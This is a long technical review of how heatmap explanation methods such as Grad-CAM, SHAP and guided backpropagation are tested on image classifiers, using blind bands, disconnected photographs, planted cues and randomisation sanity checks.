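Each score is the square root of the share of a map's squared values that fall in the band, so it isn't a percentage of the heat. A map that was equally bright everywhere would score 100 × √(54/224), or about 49. Grad-CAM's average of 22.7, which corresponds to about 5% of the squared values, is much better than that. Some of this advantage may come from the pictures, since the visible part has more room for the animal. EigenCAM does slightly worse than a uniform map.

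The measure is also lenient, because it counts only heat on pixels that provably have no influence. The head ignores nine of the 14 rows of cells, but the band covers only about the bottom three. Heat that Grad-CAM puts on the other ignored rows also comes from cells that played no part in the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues don't count this heat as an error, since the pixels beneath those cells can still affect the output through other cells.

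The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can highlight regions that had no influence on the output, even when the trained network is reasonably accurate. Most of the popular variants have the same problem because they also give each feature map a single weight. The experiment doesn't measure how often Grad-CAM misleads people in ordinary use, since nobody would normally train a network with such a mask and the pictures are close to a worst case.

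### What HiResCAM leaves out

HiResCAM's value in the table is zero because a cell with no influence has a derivative of zero, whatever layers the head contains, so the product of its derivative and activation is also zero. This doesn't depend on Draelos and Carin's proof, which doesn't cover a network with several fully connected layers.

But HiResCAM makes the opposite error by showing no heat in regions the network can see. After enlargement, its maps of the masked network are blank from pixel row 89 to the bottom. These rows make up 61% of the image, but the network is blind to only 24%. Rows 89 to 170, more than a third of the image, can still affect the output, so a doctor who assumed the blank area was irrelevant would be wrong about much of it.

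The gap arises because a cell's receptive field is much larger than the patch of image it sits over. By the rule of Araujo, Norris and Sim, a cell in VGG16's last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The fifth row of cells, the lowest that the head uses, sits over pixel rows 65 to 80, but its receptive fields extend 98 pixels down from the middle of that strip, to row 170. Everything above the blind band can therefore influence the score through a cell that sits higher up. HiResCAM attributes this influence to that cell, and the software colours the pixels that the cell sits over. The used cells cover the first 80 rows, and smooth enlargement extends the colour to row 88.

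So HiResCAM correctly identifies which cells the head uses, but a blank area on the enlarged map doesn't mean the pixels there were irrelevant. One could cover those pixels in a particular photograph and run the classifier again to find out how much they mattered.

### The theorem for untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that a simpler network shows the error before any training. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, followed by ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block of cells) and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights to the lower half of the cells are zero. The remaining weights and the filters are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value of the cell in row i and column j satisfies

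E[map(i, j)] ≥ (V − 20)/√V · √(h′w′/16π) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖

Here h × w is the size of the feature maps, h′ × w′ is their size after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the L2 norm of the patch of pixels that the cell is computed from. In both halves of the image, including the one the classifier cannot see, the right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black.

In the proof, the positive value comes from the ReLU. With random weights, each feature map's average gradient is as likely to be negative as positive. The same is true of the weighted sum at any cell where at least one filter responds, so the sum's expected value is zero. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, which makes the expected value positive. The size of the sum depends on how strongly the filters respond at the cell, and the cell's own weight in the linear layer affects it only through the average gradient.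 Two identical patches, one visible to the classifier and one hidden, therefore get the same expected heatmap value.

The condition V > 20 comes from a rough inequality near the end of the proof. The exact expression just before it is positive for any number of filters.

The theorem describes an average over random networks. In any one of them, a given hidden cell has roughly an even chance of staying dark. The more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only untrained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that networks stay close to their starting weights in some settings, but the evidence about trained networks comes from the VGG experiment. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) restates the theorem and the table with the same numbers and still names the focus on initialisation as the main limitation.

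### Four photographs, one of them connected

An earlier test made whole photographs, rather than a band, invisible to the classifier. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) based it on an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game, which uses a grid of photographs from different classes and a heatmap for one of those classes. The map's score is the share of its positive heat that falls on the photograph of that class. For a 2 × 2 grid, a perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25.

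A low score in that game is hard to interpret, because the whole grid can affect the output. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the classifier's score for the first breed, and a faithful map should mark both. Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity in a version they call DiFull. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own head, so that only the top left photograph could influence the classifier score they were explaining. They also put a photograph of the same class in the bottom right as a decoy.

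They used VGG11 and ResNet-18, and drew 2,000 maps per method from photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. The methods did very differently:

- **Gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients** scored close to 1. The derivative with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero, and only the enlargement of maps from later layers moved a little heat across the borders.
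- **Occlusion** also scored close to 1 on the image itself, since covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. It did slightly worse on later layers, where the covering patch is large compared with the feature map and overlaps the borders more.
- **Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM**, applied to the last convolutional layer, highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. All four did worse than in the ordinary grid game. A map that split its heat evenly between the real photograph and the decoy would score 0.5.
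- **Layer-CAM**, a relative of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradient, avoided the decoy and scored close to 1.
- **RISE**, which covers the image with 1,000 random masks, found the right photograph in around half the cases and gave noisy maps in the rest.

In the 2 × 2 example, the derivatives are positive in the connected quadrant and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages them, which gives a quarter of the correct weight. It applies that weight to all four quadrants, so it highlights a dog in the bottom right as strongly as an identical dog in the top left.

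RISE has a different problem. It scores a pixel by averaging the classifier's output over the masks that leave the pixel visible. A pixel with no influence still gets the average output over all masks, which is usually above zero. More masks would make the map less noisy but wouldn't bring that pixel's score to zero. So a method can fail the test even if it only changes the input and observes the output.

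A near-perfect score on DiFull is a weak reason to choose a method. In the ordinary grid game, pixel-level gradient maps had almost as much positive heat outside the right photograph as inside it. Blurring improved them a lot, and on VGG11, heavily blurred integrated gradients did better than Grad-CAM in that game. But the blur also spread some heat onto disconnected photographs and slightly lowered the DiFull score, so here too the better-looking maps were slightly less faithful.

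Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trends in seven convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet-152. They also tested layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that passes the score back through the network layer by layer, dividing it by fixed rules. The version they mainly used scored close to 1 on DiFull. But the rules depend on how the network computes its output, and Rao and colleagues show that rewriting a network, without changing any of its outputs, can give high scores to pixels with no influence.

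They call DiFull a necessary but not sufficient check because it can't show whether the heatmap highlights the right place within the connected photograph. Testing that requires experiments in which researchers themselves put the evidence in the images.

### ResNets and transformers

A standard ResNet ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so averaging the gradient loses no information. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same map at the last convolutional layer, and the failure in the 2 × 2 example can't occur there. ResNet-50 also has no blind band to highlight, because every cell of its last convolutional layer can respond to every pixel of the image.

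The theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues doesn't apply to an ordinary ResNet. It requires a separate weight for each position, so that the weights for the lower half can be zero, and average pooling rules this out. The researchers justify using a single linear layer by saying that such heads have been the dominant approach since ResNet, but they list ResNet-like networks as future work.

The protection disappears, though, if someone changes the pooling. Draelos and Carin's ResNet-34 had no average pooling, and its Grad-CAM maps were wrong for every class. Rao and colleagues' ResNet-18 pooled each photograph separately, and Grad-CAM highlighted the decoy. Taking the map from an earlier layer of an unmodified ResNet also brings the problem back, since the layers in between can treat the same pattern differently in different places. A reader therefore can't tell from the name "Grad-CAM" in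 a caption whether the map is exact over cells. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of this family of methods, concludes that the maps are not interchangeable and recommends that researchers report the evidence source and the attribution mechanism with each map.

None of these experiments included a vision transformer, but the architecture suggests that Grad-CAM can go wrong there in the same way. To apply Grad-CAM to a transformer, software arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats them as cells. The logits come from an extra token. If a patch token has almost no weight when the last attention layer updates that extra token, the derivative with respect to the patch token is close to zero, while other patch tokens have large derivatives. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the grid and applies the average to every patch token, so it would highlight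 the unused one if its values were large.

Multiplying each token by its own derivative would fix that error, but even an exact score for each token wouldn't show which pixels mattered, because earlier layers have already mixed information between the tokens. So ignoring some tokens at the end of a transformer doesn't stop the corresponding patches from affecting its output. Classifiers meant to exclude certain regions need to remove them before the tokens mix.

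Recent comparisons of heatmaps for transformers still use the older grid game. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes a new method for transformers, reports that SmoothGrad, an average of gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, scored only 30% to 34% on conventional models. Every photograph in the grid can affect the output, so a low score can mean either that the map is wrong or that the transformer used the other photographs.

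## Do heatmaps find the evidence when it is known in advance?

In the experiments with blind bands and decoys, researchers knew which region could not matter. They can also plant a cue that the classifier must use and check whether the heatmap marks it. First they change the training images so that only the cue can give high accuracy. Then they confirm that the trained network uses the cue, usually by adding it to test images or removing it and checking whether the decision changes. Finally they measure how much of the heat falls on the cue.

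### Making the cue indispensable

A network may not rely on a planted cue if it has other ways to succeed. If one of two bird species always carries a watermark, a network can reach high accuracy from the watermark, the bird, or both, so a heatmap with no heat on the watermark might be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by changing the labels before adding the cue. In a task with two classes, they kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the bird does not help predict them. They then added the cue according to the new labels, so that it predicted them perfectly.

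Any network that scores well above max(r, 1 − r) must be using the cue, so high accuracy is itself the confirmation. Luck is hardly a concern. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, the chance that a network which ignores the cue gets at least 95% right is

Σ (n = 190 to 200) C(200, n) / 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴

A network can also use the absence of a cue. Suppose one species has a watermark along the top edge and the other has it along the bottom. A network might rely only on the top edge and predict the second species whenever that edge is empty. A heatmap that highlights the empty edge would then be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted a pixel as evidence if any version of the cue could change it, whether or not the cue was present in that picture.

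They expected nearly 100% of the heat to fall within that region. That is a little too strict for some cues. To tell whether the centre of a photograph is darker than it should be, a network may compare it with the surroundings, which carry no information about the label on their own but help the network read the cue (statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables). Such comparisons hardly matter for a watermark.

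### Five cues and five heatmaps

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of several easily confused bird species and trained ResNet-34 networks from scratch to tell pairs of species apart. They added cues imitating accidents of data collection: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a vertical stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of random pixels, and a watermark reading "IMG" with four digits. They made heatmaps with gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

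Of 100 networks trained with r = 0.5, 70% passed 95% accuracy. No method consistently put nearly all its heat in the right region for these networks. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its heat in the right region, which covered 40% of the image. A map with randomly scattered heat would have averaged 40%.

Averaging the gradient loses no information in a standard ResNet, so it can't explain why Grad-CAM did poorly here. A more likely reason is that Grad-CAM highlighted cells that were responding to a cue some distance away.

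During training, accuracy rose as the networks learned the cue, so the share of heat on the cue should have risen too. It rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. Making the cue more visible, for instance by enlarging the watermark's text from 7 to 15 pixels, also helped consistently only for that combination. This is awkward because people need heatmaps most for cues they would otherwise overlook.

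Zhou and colleagues also raised r from 0.5 to 1, which made the birds informative again. The cue should then no longer get all the credit, but Shapley values give a lower bound on its share. For a perfect network, adding the cue first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. Adding the bird first raises accuracy to r at most, so the cue then adds at least 1 − r. Averaging the cue's gain over the two orders and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least 1.5 − r, or 70% at r = 0.8. As r rose, SHAP's attribution to the watermark declined as expected, while gradient saliency showed this decline only in images that carried the watermark. For the other cues, even SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, showed no such trend.

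### Heat where the digit might have been

The heatmaps often marked a watermark's location better when the watermark was present than when it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detected whether a watermark was present and output the other class by default if there was none. LIME can test the effect of a watermark by covering it, but it can't test the effect of a missing one, because covering an empty patch doesn't add a watermark.

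*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) introduced *BlockMNIST*, a simpler version of the same problem. Each image combines a handwritten digit in one block with a second block that carries no information about the class. In the basic version, the digit may be in either block. Networks learned to distinguish 2s from 4s, 3s from 7s, or all ten digits. In ordinarily trained networks, the gradient also highlighted the block without the digit, an effect the paper calls feature leakage. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, reduced the leakage.

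A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it compares both halves of the image with the same template w:

f = w · (top half) + w · (bottom half)

The gradient is w in both halves for every image, wherever the digit is. If the bottom half is blank, it contributes nothing to the score, yet the saliency map is as bright there as in the top half. The map correctly measures sensitivity, because drawing a digit in the bottom half would change the score. If the definition of reliance allows that change, the classifier does rely on the blank half. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the brightness that the classifier found its evidence there.

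### Birds in the sky and dogs in bamboo

Heatmaps had done better a year earlier, on a larger and more obvious cue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests and trained a small convolutional network to tell the animals apart. When they removed the animals, the network still classified 97% of the bare backgrounds correctly.

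They compared the maps of 15 methods with a mask that was bright on the background and dark on the animal, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. Against a second mask, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and one of those two variants, VarGrad, rose from 0.075 to 0.98. But the second mask was weighted by each method's own map of the bare background, so this comparison mainly tested whether that map stayed the same when the animal was put back.

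Zhou and colleagues objected that the correct answer was not known, because a network they trained on the same kind of images did well on backgrounds alone, animals alone, and both together. As with the max(a, b) classifier, a map that divided its heat between the background and the animal could have been right. They make a similar objection to an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), which had found that some methods were more likely than others to mark features that mattered little.

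So most of the methods put heat on the background, but this success was limited to a background that was large, visible and enough for the decision. Adebayo and colleagues then asked whether such maps would help people reject a bad classifier. They had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend it. With gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the heat was not where they expected it, yet some still recommended the background network. They more firmly rejected networks with other faults, such as wrongly labelled training images, but mostly because they saw wrong predictions.

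### Tags, stripes and blur

Several of the same researchers later tested less conspicuous cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). Their images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They paired one class with a hospital's text tag, two vertical stripes or a blurred background, then trained small convolutional networks and ResNet-50s.

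To confirm reliance, they took test images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to class j, added the cue, and counted how many switched to j:

spurious score = P(answer is j with the cue | answer is not j without it)

A network counted as relying on the cue if the score exceeded 0.85. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

The table gives the average SSIM between each method's heatmaps and a mask of the cue. In the middle row for each task, the images contain a tag but the network is normal.

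| Task | Cue and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | tag, relied on | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | tag, not relied on | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Bone age | blur, relied on | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Knee | tag, relied on | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | tag, not relied on | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
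| Knee | blur, relied on | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Dog breeds | tag, relied on | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds | tag, not relied on | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dog breeds | blur, relied on | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The second row for each task makes the first less encouraging. For dog breeds, gradient maps matched the tag better when the network did not rely on it (0.76) than when it did (0.71), so someone who saw heat on a tag could not safely conclude that the network was using it. Guided backpropagation matched the tag best for networks that relied on it, but it also had the highest false-match scores in every task.

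The blur scores are far lower than the tag scores, although the blur covers much more of the image. The measure may account for some of that gap. A tag's mask is nearly all dark, so a mostly dark heatmap resembles it wherever the heatmap's few bright pixels fall. The same heatmap would match a blurred background's mask poorly, because that mask is mostly bright. The paper's appendix also has an older-looking table for bone age in which a similar measure ranges from 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur, and nothing in the paper explains the difference. The result points in the same direction as what Zhou and colleagues found for subtle cues, but I would not rely on its exact size.

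### Confirming a suspicion and making a discovery

In all these tests, the researchers knew the cue and where to look for it. It is harder to discover a cue from a heatmap without already suspecting it. If none of the images inspected contains the tag, no heatmap can highlight it, and the only possible warning is a map that looks odd.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this by drawing maps of clean images for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks. For bone age, the SSIM between the two sets was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the reliance on the tag. The 0.75 supports this, but by their own rule of thumb, values below 0.4 mean only weak similarity. The comparison also lacks a baseline, since maps from two separately trained normal networks might differ just as much. Their conclusion is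 still plausible because a person checking a single network has no normal version to compare it with.

Their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, tested the point more directly. The researchers warned one group about possible false cues but not the other. Participants rated networks from 1 ("definitely not" fit for deployment) to 5. For a network that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been warned. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network.

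The only median rating below 3 was a 2, from participants who had the warning and used TCAV. TCAV, which is not a heatmap method, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, such as "hospital tag", using example images that the user collects. It therefore works only for a cue that somebody has thought of.

Anyone who already suspects that a classifier relies on a tag can paste the tag into some images, erase it from others, and see whether the decisions change. Adebayo and colleagues established which networks relied on the tag this way, without any heatmap. A heatmap can add a rough location to that result. The distinctive use proposed for heatmaps is finding cues that nobody already suspects, and the evidence is weakest for that use.

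*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published the same year, measured how much information explanations carry about whether a network relies on a false cue. It found that they often carry a lot, but in a form that people tend not to notice. If that is right, part of the problem is reading the maps by eye, and software that compares many maps might do better.

Researchers have also reported finding shortcuts with explanations. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used specially developed explanation techniques on networks trained without labels and report that shortcuts are widespread in them. Such cases show that explanations can lead experts to shortcuts, but they can't show how many the same experts missed, which is why the planted cues are useful.

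### Testing only the decisions that flip

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained a ResNet-50 to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, with an artificial cue added to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images. The cue was a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction. Because a network may rely on a cue in general without needing it in a particular image, they scored heatmaps only on images where adding or removing the cue reversed the decision. The score was the share of the cue's pixels that were among the hottest 10% of the heatmap's pixels.

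SHAP performed best of the five post-hoc methods. It did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to their version of SHAP, which covers the image in blocks. A block can contain a whole tag, while a thin line runs through many blocks. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the cue.

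The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, a classifier that first generates a map for each disease and then computes its decision from those maps with a simple formula. It was the only method that marked the bright lines recognisably. A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays with enlarged hearts. The text appeared clearly in the classifier's overall picture of that disease. It also appeared faintly in the picture of edema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had not tied the text to edema. The two conditions often occur together, so the classifier had apparently learned to associate the text with both. This small discovery came from a classifier built to be explained, not from a post-hoc heatmap.

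### Edited photographs

More recent work uses cues that arise from a real task. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They tested heatmaps on genuine photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region, for example by inserting an object. A mask records which region they asked the tool to edit.

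They scored each map in two ways. The first was overlap with the mask, where a score of 1 would mean that every edited pixel is hotter than every unedited pixel. The second was a causal test in which they blurred regions in order of heat and compared the average drop in the detector's score with the drop for a random map. The table shows some of the results for 200 edited photographs.

| Map | Extra drop compared with a random map (95% interval) | Overlap with the edit |
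|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.466 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | 0.112 |
| Bright blob in the centre | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | 0.462 |
| Random | 0 | 0.170 |

The region ensemble, the researchers' own method, combines three maps computed over small groups of similar pixels. It overlaps with the edits about as well as a blob painted in the middle of every picture without using the detector. Occlusion overlaps with the edits much less than the blob does, but it does much better than the blob on the causal test.

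Twelve of the 17 maps beat the random map in the causal test on edited photographs, and eight beat it on 60 fully generated images. No Grad-CAM variant beat it on either set, and Grad-CAM did worse than random on the generated images. The detector is built on a vision transformer, so these results fit the earlier concern about averaging gradients over tokens, although the study doesn't isolate the cause.

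The edited region need not be the region that the detector used, for several reasons:

- **The detector may not have noticed the edit.** It flagged only 75 of the 200 photographs. An earlier version called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map beat the random one on that version.
- **The edit may extend beyond the mask.** For one of the three editing tools, the median share of changed pixels outside the requested region was 34.5%. For the other two it was 1.14% and 0.19%.
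- **Nothing in the training forced the detector to use edits.** Kuturin and colleagues trained it to recognise fully generated images, whose traces can be spread over the whole frame. In Zhou and colleagues' design, by contrast, a network could not succeed without the cue.

The causal test also has a weakness, because its result can depend on how a region is removed. When the researchers replaced regions with an average colour instead of a blur on the earlier detector, the result for their region-based maps reversed. They did not repeat this check on the final detector. They describe their selected map as a way to locate edits rather than as an explanation.

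The same study contains a diffuse cue that nobody planted. The genuine photographs were in one file format and the generated images in another. The researchers' first detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images (area under the precision-recall curve), but only 0.7254 when they converted the generated images to the format of the genuine ones and tested it again. The drop showed that the detector had largely learned to recognise compression. Traces of compression occur all over an image, so there was no particular region for a heatmap to mark.

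### Are planted cues too artificial?

One can object that a network trained on coin-toss labels and watermarks differs from any network people use, because it has learned nothing about birds, whereas an ordinary classifier combines many weak cues. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses fully synthetic images and networks, concedes that such settings may look primitive but defends them as a controlled laboratory for testing a method before deployment.

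That defence works better for failures than for successes. A watermark that alone determines the answer is about as easy a target as a heatmap will get, so there is little reason to trust a method on harder images if it misses the watermark, and a method that finds it may still miss a weaker cue in an ordinary network. The planted cues are also less unusual than they seem, since hospital classifiers have learned from tags and scanner types that nobody planted, and the compression shortcut arose by accident in a carefully divided dataset.

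Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a heatmap method before using it to examine the real classifier. Developers should first train a classifier that has to use a known cue, then check that the method marks that cue. For example, a team worried about text on scans would add text to scans. If the method marks the text, the team has some reason to trust it with text, but still doesn't know how it handles blur, compression, or a cue that nobody on the team has thought of.

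## How can a heatmap be tested when the true evidence is unknown?

A hospital that buys a finished tumour detector can't plant a watermark in the training images, as a developer could. Nobody knows which parts of a scan the network uses, so there is no correct answer to compare the heatmap with. Researchers have found two other ways to test it. They can change the network and check whether the heatmap changes too, or they can remove pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and check how quickly the classifier's score falls.

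### Scrambling the network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It doesn't use a classifier, but the edges it marks are often on the object, and its output can look much like a heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that such a picture can't help find faults in a network, because it would be the same for every network. They proposed two tests for whether a heatmap method has the same defect.

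The weight randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and draws the heatmap again. For a linear classifier f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new map. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applies the test to deep networks, randomising the weights cumulatively from the output layer down and, in separate runs, one layer at a time. It randomises its largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 blocks.

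The label randomisation test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared heatmaps from two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network was trained until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do that by memorising the training images, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a method produces the same heatmap for a medical scan whether the network learned from correct or shuffled diagnoses, the heatmap can't show how the scan relates to its diagnosis.

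The methods fared very differently in 2018:

- **Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM** passed. Their maps changed in both tests.
- **Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM** failed. Their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.
- **Integrated gradients and gradient times input** gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks, although the signs of the scores were scrambled.

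The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. For example, suppose a digit occupies the last two pixels of a four-pixel strip, (0, 0, 1, 1). If a random network has the gradient (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2), gradient times input is (0, 0, 0.5, −0.2). Another random network with the gradient (−0.6, 0.1, −0.7, 0.4) gives (0, 0, −0.7, 0.4). The two maps have opposite signs at both of the digit's pixels, but their absolute values show the digit both times. In the experiments, too, the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the correlation between absolute values stayed high.

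According to the 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, the methods that failed had done well on other measures. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. By SSIM, the similarity index from the planted-cue experiments, its maps of Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, and SSIM may rate any two such maps as similar, so the problem could be the index. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure how similar two pictures look to a person.

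A network with random weights can also produce a meaningful-looking gradient map. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network that slides one 3 × 3 window over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine window positions covering that pixel have an active ReLU. The same ones are active throughout an evenly coloured area, so the derivative is constant there, but it changes at an edge because the set of active positions changes. The gradient map therefore outlines objects before any training. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks but don't prove it.

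### How a map can lose track of the class

A network separates classes mostly in its last layers, so a method whose maps ignore those layers can't explain why the answer was "dog". *When Explanations Lie* (2019) contains a proof that helps explain why some maps ignore them. The proof covers methods that work backward through the network, multiplying the signal at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. One such method is the z⁺ rule, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that uses only positive contributions.

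Suppose the signal has two components, starts as (1, 0) for "dog" or (0, 1) for "cat", and passes through the same matrix at every layer:

M = [[0.8, 0.4], [0.2, 0.6]]

| Layers passed | Starting from "dog" | Starting from "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 3 | (0.688, 0.312) | (0.624, 0.376) |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the two signals to 40% of what it was. After ten layers the first components differ by about 0.0001, and the heatmap for "dog" is practically the same as the one for "cat".

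In general, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, in which every column is a multiple of the same vector. The result is then a multiple of that vector, whatever signal arrives from the later layers. Software normalises the map, which removes the remaining difference in length. The proof excludes some special cases, such as columns at right angles to each other. Ordinary gradients also pass through a chain of matrices, but those contain negative entries, so the signals for different classes can remain different.

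This doesn't explain the most famous failure, guided backpropagation. That method removes negative values at each ReLU but keeps the negative weights in between, so its matrices don't meet the condition. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) makes this point and offers a broader theory, in which the signals in guided backpropagation and related methods come to align with the input image. That fits an earlier theoretical result, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

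### What passing and failing show

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method can fail the randomisation tests because of a peculiarity of the images. For example, a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A trained network should use it, and a random network will also respond to it because there is nothing else there, so correct maps for the two networks would look alike.

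In statistical terms, the choice of task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare maps across several tasks to which the same image x could belong:

effect of training on the map = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(task t | x)

Here S is the heatmap, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test corresponds to using only the natural task.

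They then built tasks that require a trained network to rely on different parts of the image than a random network would. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. They also put pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one from a chosen group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation and gradient saliency did equally well on these tasks. Both gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and when an image contained two objects, both marked the one that determined the label.

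Their evidence is a set of example maps, so it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not how reliably it does so. This refutes the strong claim that the method is independent of the network, but not the 2018 finding that the map of an ordinary photograph hardly changes when someone scrambles the layers that decide the class. That finding matters because users mostly apply heatmaps to ordinary photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tested passed the revised version.

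In 2023, Binder and colleagues objected to the cascading test for another reason. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers unchanged, so units that respond strongly to the photograph continue to do so. We should therefore expect some similarity between the old and new maps even from a good method. They also argued that the test favours noisy maps, because two noisy maps rarely resemble each other.

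A program could use a network's weights as the starting point for a random number generator and fill the heatmap with random values. Any change to the weights would give a completely different map, so the program would pass the test perfectly, even though its maps contain no information about the image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition. Passing it shows that a map is sensitive to the network, but not that the map highlights the right region. Grad-CAM passed, yet it can still highlight a band of pixels that have no effect on the network's output.

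Researchers can also design a method to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of a VGG network were randomized, and that a modified rule removed much of that structure. The new maps are more sensitive to the network's weights, but that alone doesn't mean they show the evidence more accurately.

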